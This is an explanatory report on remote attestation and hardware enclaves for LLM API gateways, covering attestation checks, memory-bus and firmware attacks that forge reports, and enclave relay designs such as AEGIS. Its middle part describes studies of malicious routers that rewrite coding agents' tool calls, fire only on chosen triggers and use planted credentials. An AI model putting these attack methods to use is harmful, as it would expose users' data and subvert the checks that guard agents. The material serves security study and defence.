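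A timestamp would also show a report's age, but many enclaves have no trustworthy clock. Birkholz and colleagues describe a third method, in which a central distributor regularly sends everyone a new identifier for the current period, so the verifier doesn't have to store a nonce for each request. But an attacker who delays these identifiers can pass off an old report as a new one.

The key hash prevents a relay attack, which the nonce can't. Suppose the hospital's software connects to an attacker's ordinary server, which forwards the nonce to a genuine enclave elsewhere and returns the enclave's report. The signature, debug flag, measurement and nonce are all correct, but the report describes the enclave, and the hospital is connected to the attacker's server. If the report also contains a hash of the enclave's connection key, the hospital's software can detect that the server is using a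 different key.

*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) describes this attack and an early defence that requires no changes to the TLS software. The defence works only while the connection's private key stays secret. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that once a report is bound to the server's certificate, a relay can succeed only if that private key or the hardware's signing key leaks. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) ties attestation to data that exists only for the current connection, because an attacker who steals a reusable key can use it on later connections. Trail of Bits likewise recommends tying attestation to a value derived from the messages that set up the connection.

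Xie and colleagues tested the roles of the nonce and the key hash in a formal model of their gateway. They used an automated prover to check the protocol against an attacker who controls the network, then removed one check at a time. The proof that the prompt stays secret failed when they removed the key hash. It still held when they removed the nonce, although the prover could no longer rule out replay. Secrecy probably held because nobody in the model steals an enclave's connection key, and a replayed report is of little use without that key. Trail of Bits assumed that an attacker might steal the key, which is why the missing nonce looked serious in WhatsApp's case.

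Even if all five checks pass, the hospital doesn't know where the machine is. AMD's endorsement covers any genuine chip, including one on the workbench of an attacker who may be able to extract its signing key. Trail of Bits found that nothing tied WhatsApp's reports to Meta's own machines, and Meta has since published the identities of its authorised hosts in external logs. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that an organisation can act as endorser for the machines it owns, and *TEE Anchor* builds on the same idea. In *PRA-TLS* (2026), the enclave encrypts the nonce with a key that differs from machine to machine, so decryption fails if an attacker has forwarded the request to another machine.

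### From a matching hash to reviewed source code

A matching hash identifies a program but does not show that it is harmless, so somebody still has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the hash. Confirming this is hard because compiling the same source twice often gives slightly different files. The compiler may record the date or the build folder, for example. A reproducible build removes such differences, so anyone who follows the published build instructions gets an identical image with an identical measurement. The hospital, or an auditor it trusts, can then review the source, build it, and use the resulting hash as the reference value.

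Xie and colleagues prove what this achieves. If the build is deterministic and the client takes its reference value from source it has rebuilt, the probability that it sends data to an enclave running anything else is at most

*P*(forged hardware evidence) + *P*(two images with the same hash) + *P*(forged operator signature).

All three should be negligible if the hardware and the cryptography are sound. The proof doesn't establish that the source code is trustworthy, which a reviewer still has to judge.

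A dishonest operator could publish a clean version of the code for reviewers and give one customer a different version with its own reference value. A transparency log, a public list that only allows additions, makes this hard to hide. The log's operator signs a single hash of all the entries and can then supply a short proof that the hash covers a given entry. When the list grows, the log's operator can also prove that the new list contains the old one unchanged. A client that requires both proofs won't accept a measurement that isn't in the public log. The log's operator could still show different lists to different clients. A single client can't detect this, so outside monitors have to compare the lists they receive.

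WhatsApp's client checks measurements against a log that Cloudflare currently runs. According to NCC Group (2025), another security firm that reviewed the system, the log's proofs cover enclave images and the prompts given to language models, among other items. But Trail of Bits found that outsiders couldn't fully reproduce the images. In 2026 it reported progress but still described full reproducibility as challenging. Researchers can therefore find out that Meta has released a new version, but they can't fully confirm which source code it came from.

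### Who approves an update

Any change to the measured code, even a one-line security fix, changes the hash. The hospital's software will reject the updated enclave until it has a new reference value.

The hospital could review and rebuild every release itself, which gives it the most control, but few hospitals have the staff, and an urgent fix would have to wait for the review. It could instead accept any measurement signed with a key it already trusts, as Xie and colleagues allow. The holder of that key could then approve a bad version, which may be a reasonable risk if the holder is an independent auditor. If the broker or the model owner holds the key, the hospital is mostly relying on that company's word again, although a public log would preserve evidence of what the company approved.

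A client could also accept any version in the log. Updates then take effect at once, but a malicious version works until somebody notices it. The log deters an operator only if people read the new entries.

Designers can reduce the number of approvals needed by measuring less code. In Xie and colleagues' prototype, billing and authentication run outside the enclave, so changes to them don't affect the measurement.

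Old approvals also have to end, so that the host can't bring back a version with a known bug. Meta's virtual machines enforce expiry dates and revocations, which requires a clock that the host can't turn back. They keep time with a counter in AMD's processors that the hypervisor can't influence, and set the clock at boot from an authenticated time server.

### Checking the virtual machine, the application and the GPU

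A single hash rarely covers everything that handles a prompt. Birkholz and colleagues describe layered attestation, in which each layer measures the next before starting it. In their example, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, which measures the operating system's kernel. The kernel could measure an application in the same way. The lower layer also has to sign the measurement or store it where the new layer can't alter it. Otherwise, a malicious layer could falsify its own measurement. Nothing measures the bottom layer, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer's description of it.

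The attestation report for a confidential virtual machine often covers nothing above the operating system. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, Confidential AI's account of its own product, describes a system that runs applications in containers, which start after the virtual machine has launched. In this system, the report covers the software that starts the containers but not the containers themselves. Two different applications on the same machine therefore have the same attestation, and a key service that relied on it alone could give one application the other's keys.

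Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, add another reason to check the application separately. Cloud companies commonly manage containers with a program called Kubernetes, whose administrators can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine. The machine's attestation report stays valid while an administrator reads the data. EnclaveX tries to prevent this with three checks:

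- For the virtual machine, the hardware measures the firmware, which then measures the operating system. The operating system includes a special kernel module for attestation and has memory dumps disabled.
- For the GPU, a verifier checks the signature on its report, asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of the certificates, and compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values.
- For the application, the kernel module hashes the program and signs the result.

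An attestation service coordinates these checks. It runs in its own enclave so that users can verify it first. It gives the kernel module a signing key only after the virtual machine and the GPU have passed attestation. It then compares the application's hash with the user's policy and releases the data keys if they match. This design is meant to prevent an administrator who gets into the virtual machine from obtaining those keys.

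The protection against administrators depends on the virtual machine's kernel. The processor doesn't sign the application's hash itself, and in the tested configuration EnclaveX added no memory encryption within the virtual machine. An attacker who took over the kernel could presumably forge the application's evidence or read its keys.

Schambach and colleagues ran each kind of attestation 100 times on a server with Intel TDX and an Nvidia H200. Checking the virtual machine and the GPU took 1.16 seconds on average, and checking the application added 0.015 seconds. The second figure is rough, since its standard deviation was ten times the mean. The test also left out important parts of the procedure. Intel's verification software didn't recognise the pre-production processor, so the team skipped Intel's verification step. They also skipped GPU measurements that their verifier didn't recognise,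 and installed the module's signing key by hand. The application did nothing except exit. These results suggest that checking an application adds little time, but they don't show that the complete chain works.

In WhatsApp's system, Meta's virtual machine instead checks the GPU's report while booting and shuts down if the check fails. The hardware's measurement of the virtual machine includes the code that performs this check, so a measurement that the phone recognises implies that the check took place.

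### Using key release to enforce the result

Attestation only produces evidence, which a careless client can ignore. Key release makes the check unavoidable for anyone who needs the protected data, because a machine that fails the check doesn't get the key to decrypt it.

Confidential AI gives the example of a company that licenses an expensive model to a customer to run on the customer's own machines. The company's policy specifies both the program and its start-up arguments, so the customer can't get the key by running the right program with different arguments. The arguments matter because they might, for instance, make the program write its data to disk.

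Similarly, the hospital's client withholds a note until the checks have passed. The cloud company can still run any program it likes, but an unapproved one won't receive the weights or the note. If somebody discovers a flaw in the approved program, the key service can refuse later requests for the key, but it can't take the key back from an enclave that is already running.

### What the measurement leaves out

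A measurement is a hash of the program as it was at launch. If an attacker later takes over the program through a malformed prompt, the measurement stays the same even though the program behaves differently. A fresh nonce proves that the hardware signed the report recently, but the measurement in the report may be much older. For example, a virtual machine that started a month ago will return today's nonce with a month-old measurement. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that an attester's state can change immediately after it produces evidence. The client that Xie and colleagues built checks the enclave once per session. More frequent checks would detect a restart with different code, but they would miss a break-in that left the measurement unchanged.

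The measurement also omits configuration that arrives after launch. After the hardware had computed the hash, WhatsApp's virtual machines loaded environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. One variable, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load an extra library into a program. A malicious insider at Meta could have used it to add code that logged every message, and the attestation would still have passed. Trail of Bits found a similar gap in the tables that describe a machine's hardware to the operating system. A hostile hypervisor could have used these tables to describe fake devices with access to protected memory.

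Meta fixed the first problem by restricting what the variables may contain and rejecting dangerous ones. For the second, it wrote a bootloader that verifies the tables, so tampering now changes the measurement. Trail of Bits treats these as implementation errors, not flaws in the TEE concept, but expects other deployments to repeat them.

The hospital could easily run into this problem if the broker's gateway reads its rules for removing patients' names from a file after start-up, because the measurement is then the same whether the rules are switched on or off. Routing instructions and model weights loaded after start-up create the same problem. The generic loader in the reference design contains no weights, so its hash doesn't identify the model it later loads.

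The enclave can also hash the rules or the weights itself and bind that hash to the signed evidence. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a similar method for public agencies that use language models to help score grant applications. An auditor could confirm that the agency used the declared model and scoring rules without revealing the rules to applicants, who might otherwise tailor their proposals to them.

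Finally, the verifier may belong to the party that the hospital wants to check. If the cloud company runs the verifier, the hospital has only the company's word that the check passed. The hospital can require the verifier to run in an enclave and prove its own identity first, as EnclaveX does with its attestation service. But a program on the hospital's side has to check that proof, and the hospital has to trust whoever wrote the program. WhatsApp's users have to trust Meta in this way, because Meta writes both the server software and the app that checks the servers. Outside audits make this less worrying. Under any arrangement, the hospital still has to trust the chip maker, whose certificates are its evidence that the hardware is genuine.

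## Can the hardware's evidence be forged?

The hardware's evidence can be forged. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced that they had extracted signing keys from Intel servers with up-to-date firmware. With such a key, an attacker can sign a convincing attestation report for any program on any computer, even one without an enclave. The attack, TEE.fail, requires physical access to a server, and Intel and AMD say they don't claim that their products withstand such attacks. In 2026, other researchers forged AMD's reports using software alone.

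### Attacks on the memory modules

A server's memory modules are separate boards plugged into the motherboard, so an enclave's data has to travel between them and the processor. The data is encrypted on the way, but anyone who can open the machine can fit an interposer, a small board that sits between a module and its socket. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) describes how to build one for DDR5, the current generation of server memory, for under $1,000 using tweezers, a simple soldering iron and second-hand parts. Earlier research had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

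The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system, because the attack uses a modified kernel. This would make the attack hard for a burglar, but the server's owner already has both kinds of access.

TEE.fail works because Intel and AMD server chips encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address under the same key always produces the same ciphertext. An observer without the key can still recognise repeated values, and if a location can hold only a few possible values, the observer can match each one to its ciphertext. Intel's older SGX for personal computers prevented this by varying the encryption on every write, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel changed the design for servers so that it could protect up to a terabyte.

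Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected. Chuang and colleagues tested the fifth generation, along with AMD's Zen 5 chips. The results were worse for Intel, whose SGX and TDX both rely on a single Intel-signed enclave to certify the keys that sign attestation reports. The team extracted that enclave's key and could then certify signing keys of their own. On AMD, they extracted keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptography library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. Those keys belonged to the customer's software, not to AMD's attestation system.

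With the Intel key, the team could also get past Nvidia's attestation without breaking the GPU. Trusted software in the virtual machine normally confirms which GPU is attached, but an attacker with the key can forge an Intel report that shows this software running when it isn't. The team attacked a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, both built on dstack, a kit for running containers under TDX. In both cases they presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer, passed the check, and ran the workload without any TEE protection.

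Two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, targeted third-generation Xeon servers with older DDR4 memory. WireTap came from the same two universities as TEE.fail and also reads ciphertext. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, makes several addresses point to the same memory location, so the attacker can read and alter protected data. KU Leuven says that Intel and AMD had fixed a related 2024 attack in software, but that the underlying hardware remained exposed.

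*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., September 2026) describes an attack that drops writes to DDR5 memory. The processor then reads old data, which still decrypts correctly, and cannot tell that it is out of date. Varying the encryption wouldn't stop this attack, because the attacker doesn't need to read the ciphertext. The processor would also need to check that the data is current. Earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and slowed the memory down, which made them easier to notice. The DDRop board runs at full speed, and an attacker can install it in minutes.

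| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | Method | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* | Reads ciphertext | Exposed SGX's signing key |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Redirects addresses | Can expose SGX's signing keys, according to Intel |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Reads ciphertext | Exposed the key behind SGX and TDX reports |
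| DDRop | DDR5 | Under $200, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* | Discards writes | Allowed forged TDX reports; more limited effect on AMD |

### Who can open the server?

Intel and AMD place these attacks outside their threat models. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix for TEE.fail. Intel points out that it described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021, and says relying parties should understand how the platforms they trust are physically protected. That advice is reasonable, but the hospital can't get this information from a standard attestation report.

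How much the exclusion matters depends on where the server is. In a hyperscale cloud (one of the few very large providers), the technicians who replace memory modules may have no control over the host's software, and the administrators who do may never enter the building. An attacker would need both kinds of access and would have to find the right machine among a great many. The provider could still arrange an attack itself, or a government could order it to. A bribed technician is also a greater threat when the attack uses a board that takes minutes to install than when it required a bench full of laboratory equipment.

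At a small hosting firm, the same two or three people may both install and administer the servers, so one dishonest employee could do everything TEE.fail requires.

The worst case is a broker that runs its gateway in its own rack. The broker owns the machine, controls the operating system and has as long as it likes to tamper with the hardware. The hospital wanted the enclave largely to protect against the broker, but the chip makers don't promise protection against someone in that position. The enclave still helps against a remote intruder who breaks into the host, or an employee who might read a log file but wouldn't tamper with the hardware.

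Physical security at one site isn't enough if an attacker can steal signing keys from machines elsewhere. To impersonate a gateway in a guarded data centre, an attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home and use it to sign a report. A client that doesn't check which machine the report came from can't tell the difference. Chuang and colleagues found this gap in blockchain networks that let anyone join from anywhere with a valid report. They showed that a dishonest operator of BuilderNet, an Ethereum system that processes millions of dollars a month, could steal its configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection.

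### Attacks by software alone

The vendors claim to protect a virtual machine from software-only attacks by a malicious host. Researchers have broken that protection several times, and the vendors have usually issued fixes.

*StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, describes an attack in which the host moves a virtual machine's stack pointer, the value that tells a program where its working data is. The attacker can then redirect a program inside the virtual machine and run code there. According to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), the researchers recovered a private key from a single faulty signature. AMD released updates in July and October 2025, before the flaw was disclosed in January 2026. The attacker runs a program on the same processor core as the victim, so the researchers also suggest temporarily disabling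 hyperthreading, which lets programs share a core, for the most sensitive virtual machines.

The Fabricked attack directly affects attestation. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes how a team at ETH Zurich used malicious motherboard firmware to prevent AMD's memory protection from being set up, while the machine reported that set-up had succeeded. The host could then read and change the virtual machine's memory, switch on debug mode after attestation, or make a malicious image pass as an approved one. The attack worked every time on Zen 5 chips. AMD has published firmware updates for Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5.

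Intel's TDX had a comparable flaw. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities, including one that let the host make a virtual machine debuggable while moving it to another server, and then compromise the virtual machine completely.

Side channels reveal less, but they are harder to remove. TDXRay, a technique from 2026 research, lets a host trace which small blocks of memory a TDX virtual machine uses. AMD assessed what the work means for its own chips in a document also titled *TDXRay*, where it calls such techniques known and out of scope. It advises developers to use constant-time algorithms, whose running time doesn't depend on secret data. Cryptographic libraries often do this already. A gateway's content filter would be harder to write that way, because it normally handles different text differently.

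Traffic also leaks information through its size and timing, as in Gu and colleagues' tests on the H100. A gateway adds to this leak because when it blocks a note, it quickly returns a short reply and sends nothing to the model, so an observer on both connections could guess which requests it refused. These leaks don't help anyone forge a report.

### A broken machine or a stolen key

For a gateway that relies on attestation, losing the secrecy of one machine is very different from losing a signing key.

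An attacker who uses StackWarp against the broker's gateway can read the notes that pass through it, steal the broker's credentials with model providers, and switch off the code that removes patients' names. None of this changes the gateway's measurement. The damage is limited to that machine and whatever the stolen credentials give access to.

An attack on one machine can compromise others if they share secrets. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on Secret, a blockchain network whose validators (the machines that process its transactions) all keep the same master key in their enclaves. They extracted a key from one enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which broke the confidentiality of the whole network without their having to forge a report. A broker that gives every gateway the same long-lived credentials creates a similar risk.

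With a stolen signing key, the attacker can impersonate the gateway without breaking into it. They can take its published source code, add a line that copies every note, and run the result on an ordinary computer. They then sign a report containing the approved gateway's measurement, the hospital's nonce and the hash of their own connection key. Every check described in the previous section passes, apart from any check of the machine's identity.

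The attacker still has to get the hospital to connect to the fake gateway. That is easy for the broker and probably for the cloud company, since both already handle the traffic, but harder for an outsider. A key service that answers anyone with an acceptable report is more exposed, because the attacker can ask it directly for the weights' key or the broker's credentials. If a genuine gateway checks the model's enclave before forwarding a note, an attacker can also use a forged report to make it send the note to an unprotected machine.

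A stolen signing key doesn't let the attacker decrypt notes the hospital already sent to a genuine enclave, because the key only signs reports.

### Restoring trust after an attack

A firmware update can fix a software flaw, but the hospital also needs proof that the host installed it. AMD's version-specific signing keys provide it. In simplified form, the chip starts with a secret root seed, *S*₂₅₅, and hashes it repeatedly:

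*S*ᵢ₋₁ = hash(*S*ᵢ)

The chip derives the key for version 10 of the firmware from *S*₁₀. An attacker who breaks that version can calculate *S*₉ and everything below it, but can't reverse the hash to find *S*₁₁. The hospital can therefore require version 11 and reject anything an attacker signs with older keys. The real scheme repeats this chain for several layers of firmware.

The scheme depends on keeping *S*₂₅₅ secret. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root seed from AMD's EPYC Milan chips, the first generation to support SEV-SNP, using only software. They needed full control of the host and a way to replace its firmware with an older version, which they did through the server's remote management controller. With the seed, an attacker can calculate the key for every firmware version, including those AMD hasn't released yet. On Milan chips, this defeats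 Meta's safeguard for WhatsApp, which is to take the firmware version from AMD's certificate. An update can't make the seed secret again, so a cautious client would stop accepting Milan chips.

Fabricked is easier to recover from. As described, it makes a genuine machine produce false reports but doesn't extract the root seed from the chip. Once the host installs the fix, a client that requires the new version can trust the machine again.

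Even ordinary updates take time. Intel supplied fixes for the TDX flaws between September and December 2025. It planned to start TCB Recovery, the process that lets relying parties check whether a platform has the updates, only after publishing the flaws on 10 February 2026. Until then, an unpatched machine could presumably still look current. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, notes that in 2022 some vulnerable machines kept a trusted status for months after researchers disclosed their flaws. AMD's response to two other attacks on SEV-SNP, Mior and Skyfall, is still incomplete as of October 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), AMD dated its first fixes 12 August but planned to give server makers the remaining platform firmware in November and December.

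No software update is coming for TEE.fail or DDRop. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors through microcode. It offers an optional integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, which gives extra protection against the address redirection in Battering RAM. But this mode checks memory for changes, so it wouldn't prevent TEE.fail, which only reads memory. Replacing a stolen key helps only briefly if the attacker still has the server and can extract the new one.

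A vendor can also revoke the certificate behind a stolen key, but it must first know which key was stolen, and a forged report looks the same as a real one. Revoking every key on the affected processors would shut out honest customers along with attackers. A lasting fix requires new hardware that varies its encryption and checks that data is current. *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for such a fix as unrealistic as of 2026.

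Fixing the machine also doesn't recover what the attacker took. The broker can replace the credentials it uses with model providers, but the hospital can't make a leaked note private again, and a model owner can't recall copied weights.

### Checking which machine signed the report

Until better hardware arrives, the hospital can protect itself by rejecting reports from machines that are not on an approved list. Each processor has a permanent identifier, and the vendor's certificate links the signing key to it. If an attacker steals a key from a server at home, the certificate still links that key to the home server. If the list includes only machines in guarded data centres, the hospital will reject a report forged with that key.

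In *TEE Anchor*, the organisation that manages a machine signs a certificate for the processor's identifier, and the verifier compares the certified identifier with the one in the vendor's evidence. In tests, this added about 5 milliseconds to verification. The organisation can withdraw a certificate when it sells a machine or suspects a compromise, without waiting for Intel or AMD.

Intel proposed a similar method, which Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) specify in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) instead uses a TPM, a separate security component that can be a physical chip or a virtual one run by the cloud company. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* says this design combines two roots of trust, the chip manufacturer and the data-centre operator.

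| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Hardware covered | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK, a signing key for a cloud provider | AMD, for a registered cloud provider | SEV-SNP | Apparently not open to other organisations |
| Intel's ownership endorsement | The machine's owner | SGX and TDX | Works only with Intel's identifiers |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that manages machines | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA | Prototype, with the Arm version tested only in emulation |
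| Proof of Cloud's data-centre assurance | The cloud provider, through a TPM | Confidential virtual machines | Takes 300–550 ms per TPM report and adds the TPM's own weaknesses |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance registry | Several independent organisations | Machines with a verifiable chip identifier | Needs costly inspections and a majority vote |

*TEE Anchor*, the source of this comparison, may favour a lightweight design because its author works for a company that developed one of the methods. The registry's inspections are expensive, but they give the hospital evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the owner. A certificate from the owner proves who claims the machine, but the hospital still has to trust the owner to guard it. If the owner is the broker, the certificate only confirms that the machine belongs to the party the hospital is worried about.

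The hospital could instead require the broker to run its gateway on a machine rented from a large cloud company, and could check for that company's certificate. The broker would then have no physical access and no control of the host. The cloud company would have both, so a list of its machines can't protect the hospital from the cloud company. If someone stole a key from a machine on the list, the list would also fail until the cloud company noticed and withdrew the certificate.

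How much security a second chip maker's evidence adds depends on how the two reports are tied to one computer. The dstack applications had reports from both Intel and Nvidia, but Chuang and colleagues passed both checks with a forged Intel report and a borrowed Nvidia one. The Nvidia report would have helped only if something other than the broken Intel system had tied it to the same computer.

A key service could also split the weights' key between an Intel machine and an AMD machine, so that stealing one half isn't enough. That protects the key in storage, but some machine has to combine the halves to use the key. If the gateway runs on Intel and the model on AMD, both machines see the note in plaintext, and an attacker who breaks either one can read it. Using two vendors is more useful for detecting tampering. The hospital could send the same note through gateways on both kinds of hardware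 and compare the filtered versions, provided the filter always gives the same output for the same input. To hide a change, the attacker would have to make it on both machines. But the hospital would have to run the filter twice, and an attacker could read the note by breaking either gateway.

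## What is gained by running the gateway inside an enclave?

If the broker runs its gateway in an enclave, and the hospital's software checks the attestation report before sending a note, the broker can pass the note on without being able to read or change it. Two prototypes from June 2026 do this. One only forwards messages, while the other also enforces rules about which model provider may receive them. Both run on AWS Nitro Enclaves, so the hospital has to trust Amazon.

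### What gateway operators do with plaintext

Researchers often call commercial gateways "routers" or "relays". In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers bought from Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and 400 free ones from public communities.

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post based on the study's full text, describes the method. The team opened an account with each router and connected a coding agent (a program that lets a model write and run code) through it. The agent's tasks led the model to produce tool calls, instructions for the agent to run a command or install a package. The team ran every returned tool call in a sandbox and looked for unexpected network connections and file changes. They counted a router as malicious only if it rewrote a tool call to use an attacker-controlled command or package. They also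 planted canary credentials, working AWS logins that exist only to reveal who uses them.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under chosen conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Took money from a planted Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |

One router attacked only after the first 50 requests, and another only when the agent was running commands without asking its user and the project was written in Rust or Go. A short test would have missed both, so other routers in the sample may have had triggers that the team never activated. But the sample came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities and left out enterprise services, so these rates don't apply to gateways in general.

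An honest operator's customers can also be exposed, because routers often buy access from other routers and a customer sees only the first one in the chain. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured relays as decoys, which soon carried other people's traffic. The decoys processed about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking. The users had probably never heard of the decoys.

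In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 and found less serious problems. They confirmed no malicious insertions in 3,332 responses, but four relays returned tool calls even though the request had disabled them, and five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for the same request. These results don't contradict the earlier study, because Wu and colleagues chose services with English websites and card payments, and sent simple requests that contained no credentials to steal and did not ask an agent to run commands.

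Users can defend themselves to some extent. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that blocks downloads from unapproved websites and installation of unapproved packages. It stopped every ordinary attack in their artificial test set and blocked 1% of harmless commands. An attacker who knew about the filter got past it every time, for instance by putting the malicious file on an approved website. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that safeguards on the user's side reduce the risk but don't restore full control.

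Model providers could sign their responses so that users would notice any change. Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signs its tool calls. A signature also wouldn't keep passwords or patient notes private, because the router reads them before the provider does.

### AEGIS keeps only the relay in the enclave

AEGIS, the prototype by Xie and colleagues discussed earlier, divides the gateway according to which parts need to see plaintext. The user's encrypted connection ends inside the enclave, which also contains the code that forwards requests and responses and the list of permitted destinations. Everything else runs on the ordinary host: authentication, account selection, storage of the providers' credentials, billing and the management interface.

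A note from the hospital would go through AEGIS like this:

1. The hospital's application sends the note to a sidecar, a small program on the hospital's own computer.
2. The sidecar requests an attestation report from the enclave and checks it. If any check fails, it sends nothing.
3. If the checks pass, the sidecar encrypts the note and the hospital's gateway credential and sends them to the enclave. The host carries only ciphertext.
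4. The enclave gives the host the gateway credential and some labels, such as the model's name. The host confirms that the hospital has an account, chooses one of the broker's accounts with a provider, and returns that account's credential with the name of a destination.
5. The enclave looks up this name in its own list and opens a TLS connection to the address it finds there. It replaces the hospital's credential with the provider's and forwards the note unchanged.
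6. As the answer arrives, the enclave forwards each piece unchanged. It reports token counts, timing and success or failure to the host for billing.

The host and the enclave communicate through two calls with 18 fields in total. None of the fields can hold a network address or any part of the note. The host can therefore choose among approved destinations but can't add one. The list of approved destinations is part of the measured image, so adding a destination requires the hospital's approval.

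The fixed list prevents an attack that encryption alone would allow. If the host could supply an address, the broker could direct the enclave to the broker's own server, and the enclave would deliver the note there over a secure connection.

### Auditing the relay

Before using AEGIS, the hospital follows a procedure that Xie and colleagues call ARPA, for audit, reproduce, pin and attest. It audits the source code and reproduces the build as described earlier. If the build's measurement matches the one the broker signed and publicly logged, the hospital pins that measurement by storing it in the sidecar. It repeats these three steps only when the relay changes, while attestation happens at the start of every session.

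The 851 lines of relay code are few enough for a person, or a user's own coding agent, to review. A broader count gives 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for an open-source enclave gateway from the company OpenGradient, which also chooses providers and handles payments inside the enclave. Neither count for AEGIS covers everything the hospital has to trust. The enclave also contains a base image and a networking toolkit, and a separate toolchain builds the whole image. Xie and colleagues expect the wider community to audit these shared parts once for everyone. Until then, the hospital is relying on code that perhaps nobody has reviewed for this purpose.

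To test whether coding agents could do the audit, Xie and colleagues planted ten faults, one at a time, in a minimal version of the code. Anthropic's Claude Code found all ten. Codex found eight, missing a mismatch between a destination's hostname and path, and a change that let the host control which model the request named. Neither agent raised a false alarm on the clean version.

Xie and colleagues present this small test as a pilot. The two faults Codex missed matter because they would let the host influence where a request goes or what it contains, which the design is supposed to prevent. A dishonest broker would also try to make its change look innocent, so the change would be harder to detect than an isolated fault in a small sample.

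### Attack tests and delay

Xie and colleagues tried the attacks described in the first section, from rewriting commands to stealing passwords, on an ordinary gateway and on AEGIS. All of them succeeded on the ordinary gateway but failed on AEGIS, where the host no longer has the plaintext that each attack needs.

The team also tested other forms of host misbehavior. When the host specified an unknown destination, the enclave rejected the request. When a provider's response redirected the request to another address, the enclave passed the redirect to the client instead of following it. When the team replaced the enclave's certificate after the sidecar had checked it, the connection failed before any request went through. A capture of the host's network traffic during a live request contained only ciphertext.

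These tests confirm that the guards work against attacks the designers had anticipated. For other attacks, Xie and colleagues offer a proof that the host can't tell which of two notes the hospital sent if both lead to the same message sizes, timing, token counts and choice of provider. The proof assumes that the hardware and the encrypted connections are secure, and that the relay leaks nothing through its logs, error messages or other outputs. The team supports that last assumption with tests and code review, and leaves a machine-checked proof of it to future work.

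AEGIS added a median delay of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, compared with 3.7 for the same relay outside an enclave, so the protection added 2.0. These measurements used a local server in place of a model provider. Requests to real providers took about a second, so the hospital wouldn't notice the difference for a text note. A 4-megabyte request, such as one with a medical image attached, would take an extra 183 milliseconds. Starting an attested session took another 12 milliseconds.

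The broker could still learn a lot about a model's answers from encrypted traffic. When a model streams its answer token by token, the size of each encrypted piece reveals the approximate length of each token. Xie and colleagues cite earlier research that reconstructed text from these lengths. A gateway operator is well placed to attempt such reconstruction because it carries all the traffic and can send its own prompts to collect training examples. AEGIS doesn't pad messages to hide their length, but an enclave gateway could include padding in its measured code, and the broker then couldn't turn it off without changing the measurement.

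### A gateway that follows the client's contract

AEGIS lets the host choose any destination on its list. The hospital may want more control, such as requiring its preferred provider and allowing a backup only when that provider is unavailable. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, by Fei Wang and Zebai Tian, describes a gateway that enforces such rules inside the enclave and signs a receipt for each completed request.

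The hospital attaches a contract to its request. The contract specifies:

- the permitted routes, each of which names a provider, a model, an account and a network address;
- the routes on which the request may start;
- the permitted fallbacks, each of which names two routes and the kinds of failure that allow a switch from one to the other;
- the maximum number of attempts;
- a hash of the agreed price list.

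The broker signs a policy in the same format, and the code in the enclave calculates what both documents allow. If *P* is the broker's policy and *C* is the hospital's contract, then

permitted routes = routes(*P*) ∩ routes(*C*)

maximum attempts = min(attempts(*P*), attempts(*C*)).

The broker and the hospital must also both allow any starting route or fallback. If the broker allows routes A, B and D with up to four attempts, and the hospital allows A and B with up to two, the request may use A and B with up to two attempts. The broker can therefore restrict the hospital's choices but not add to them. The enclave rejects the request before contacting any provider if no permitted starting route remains or if the price lists differ.

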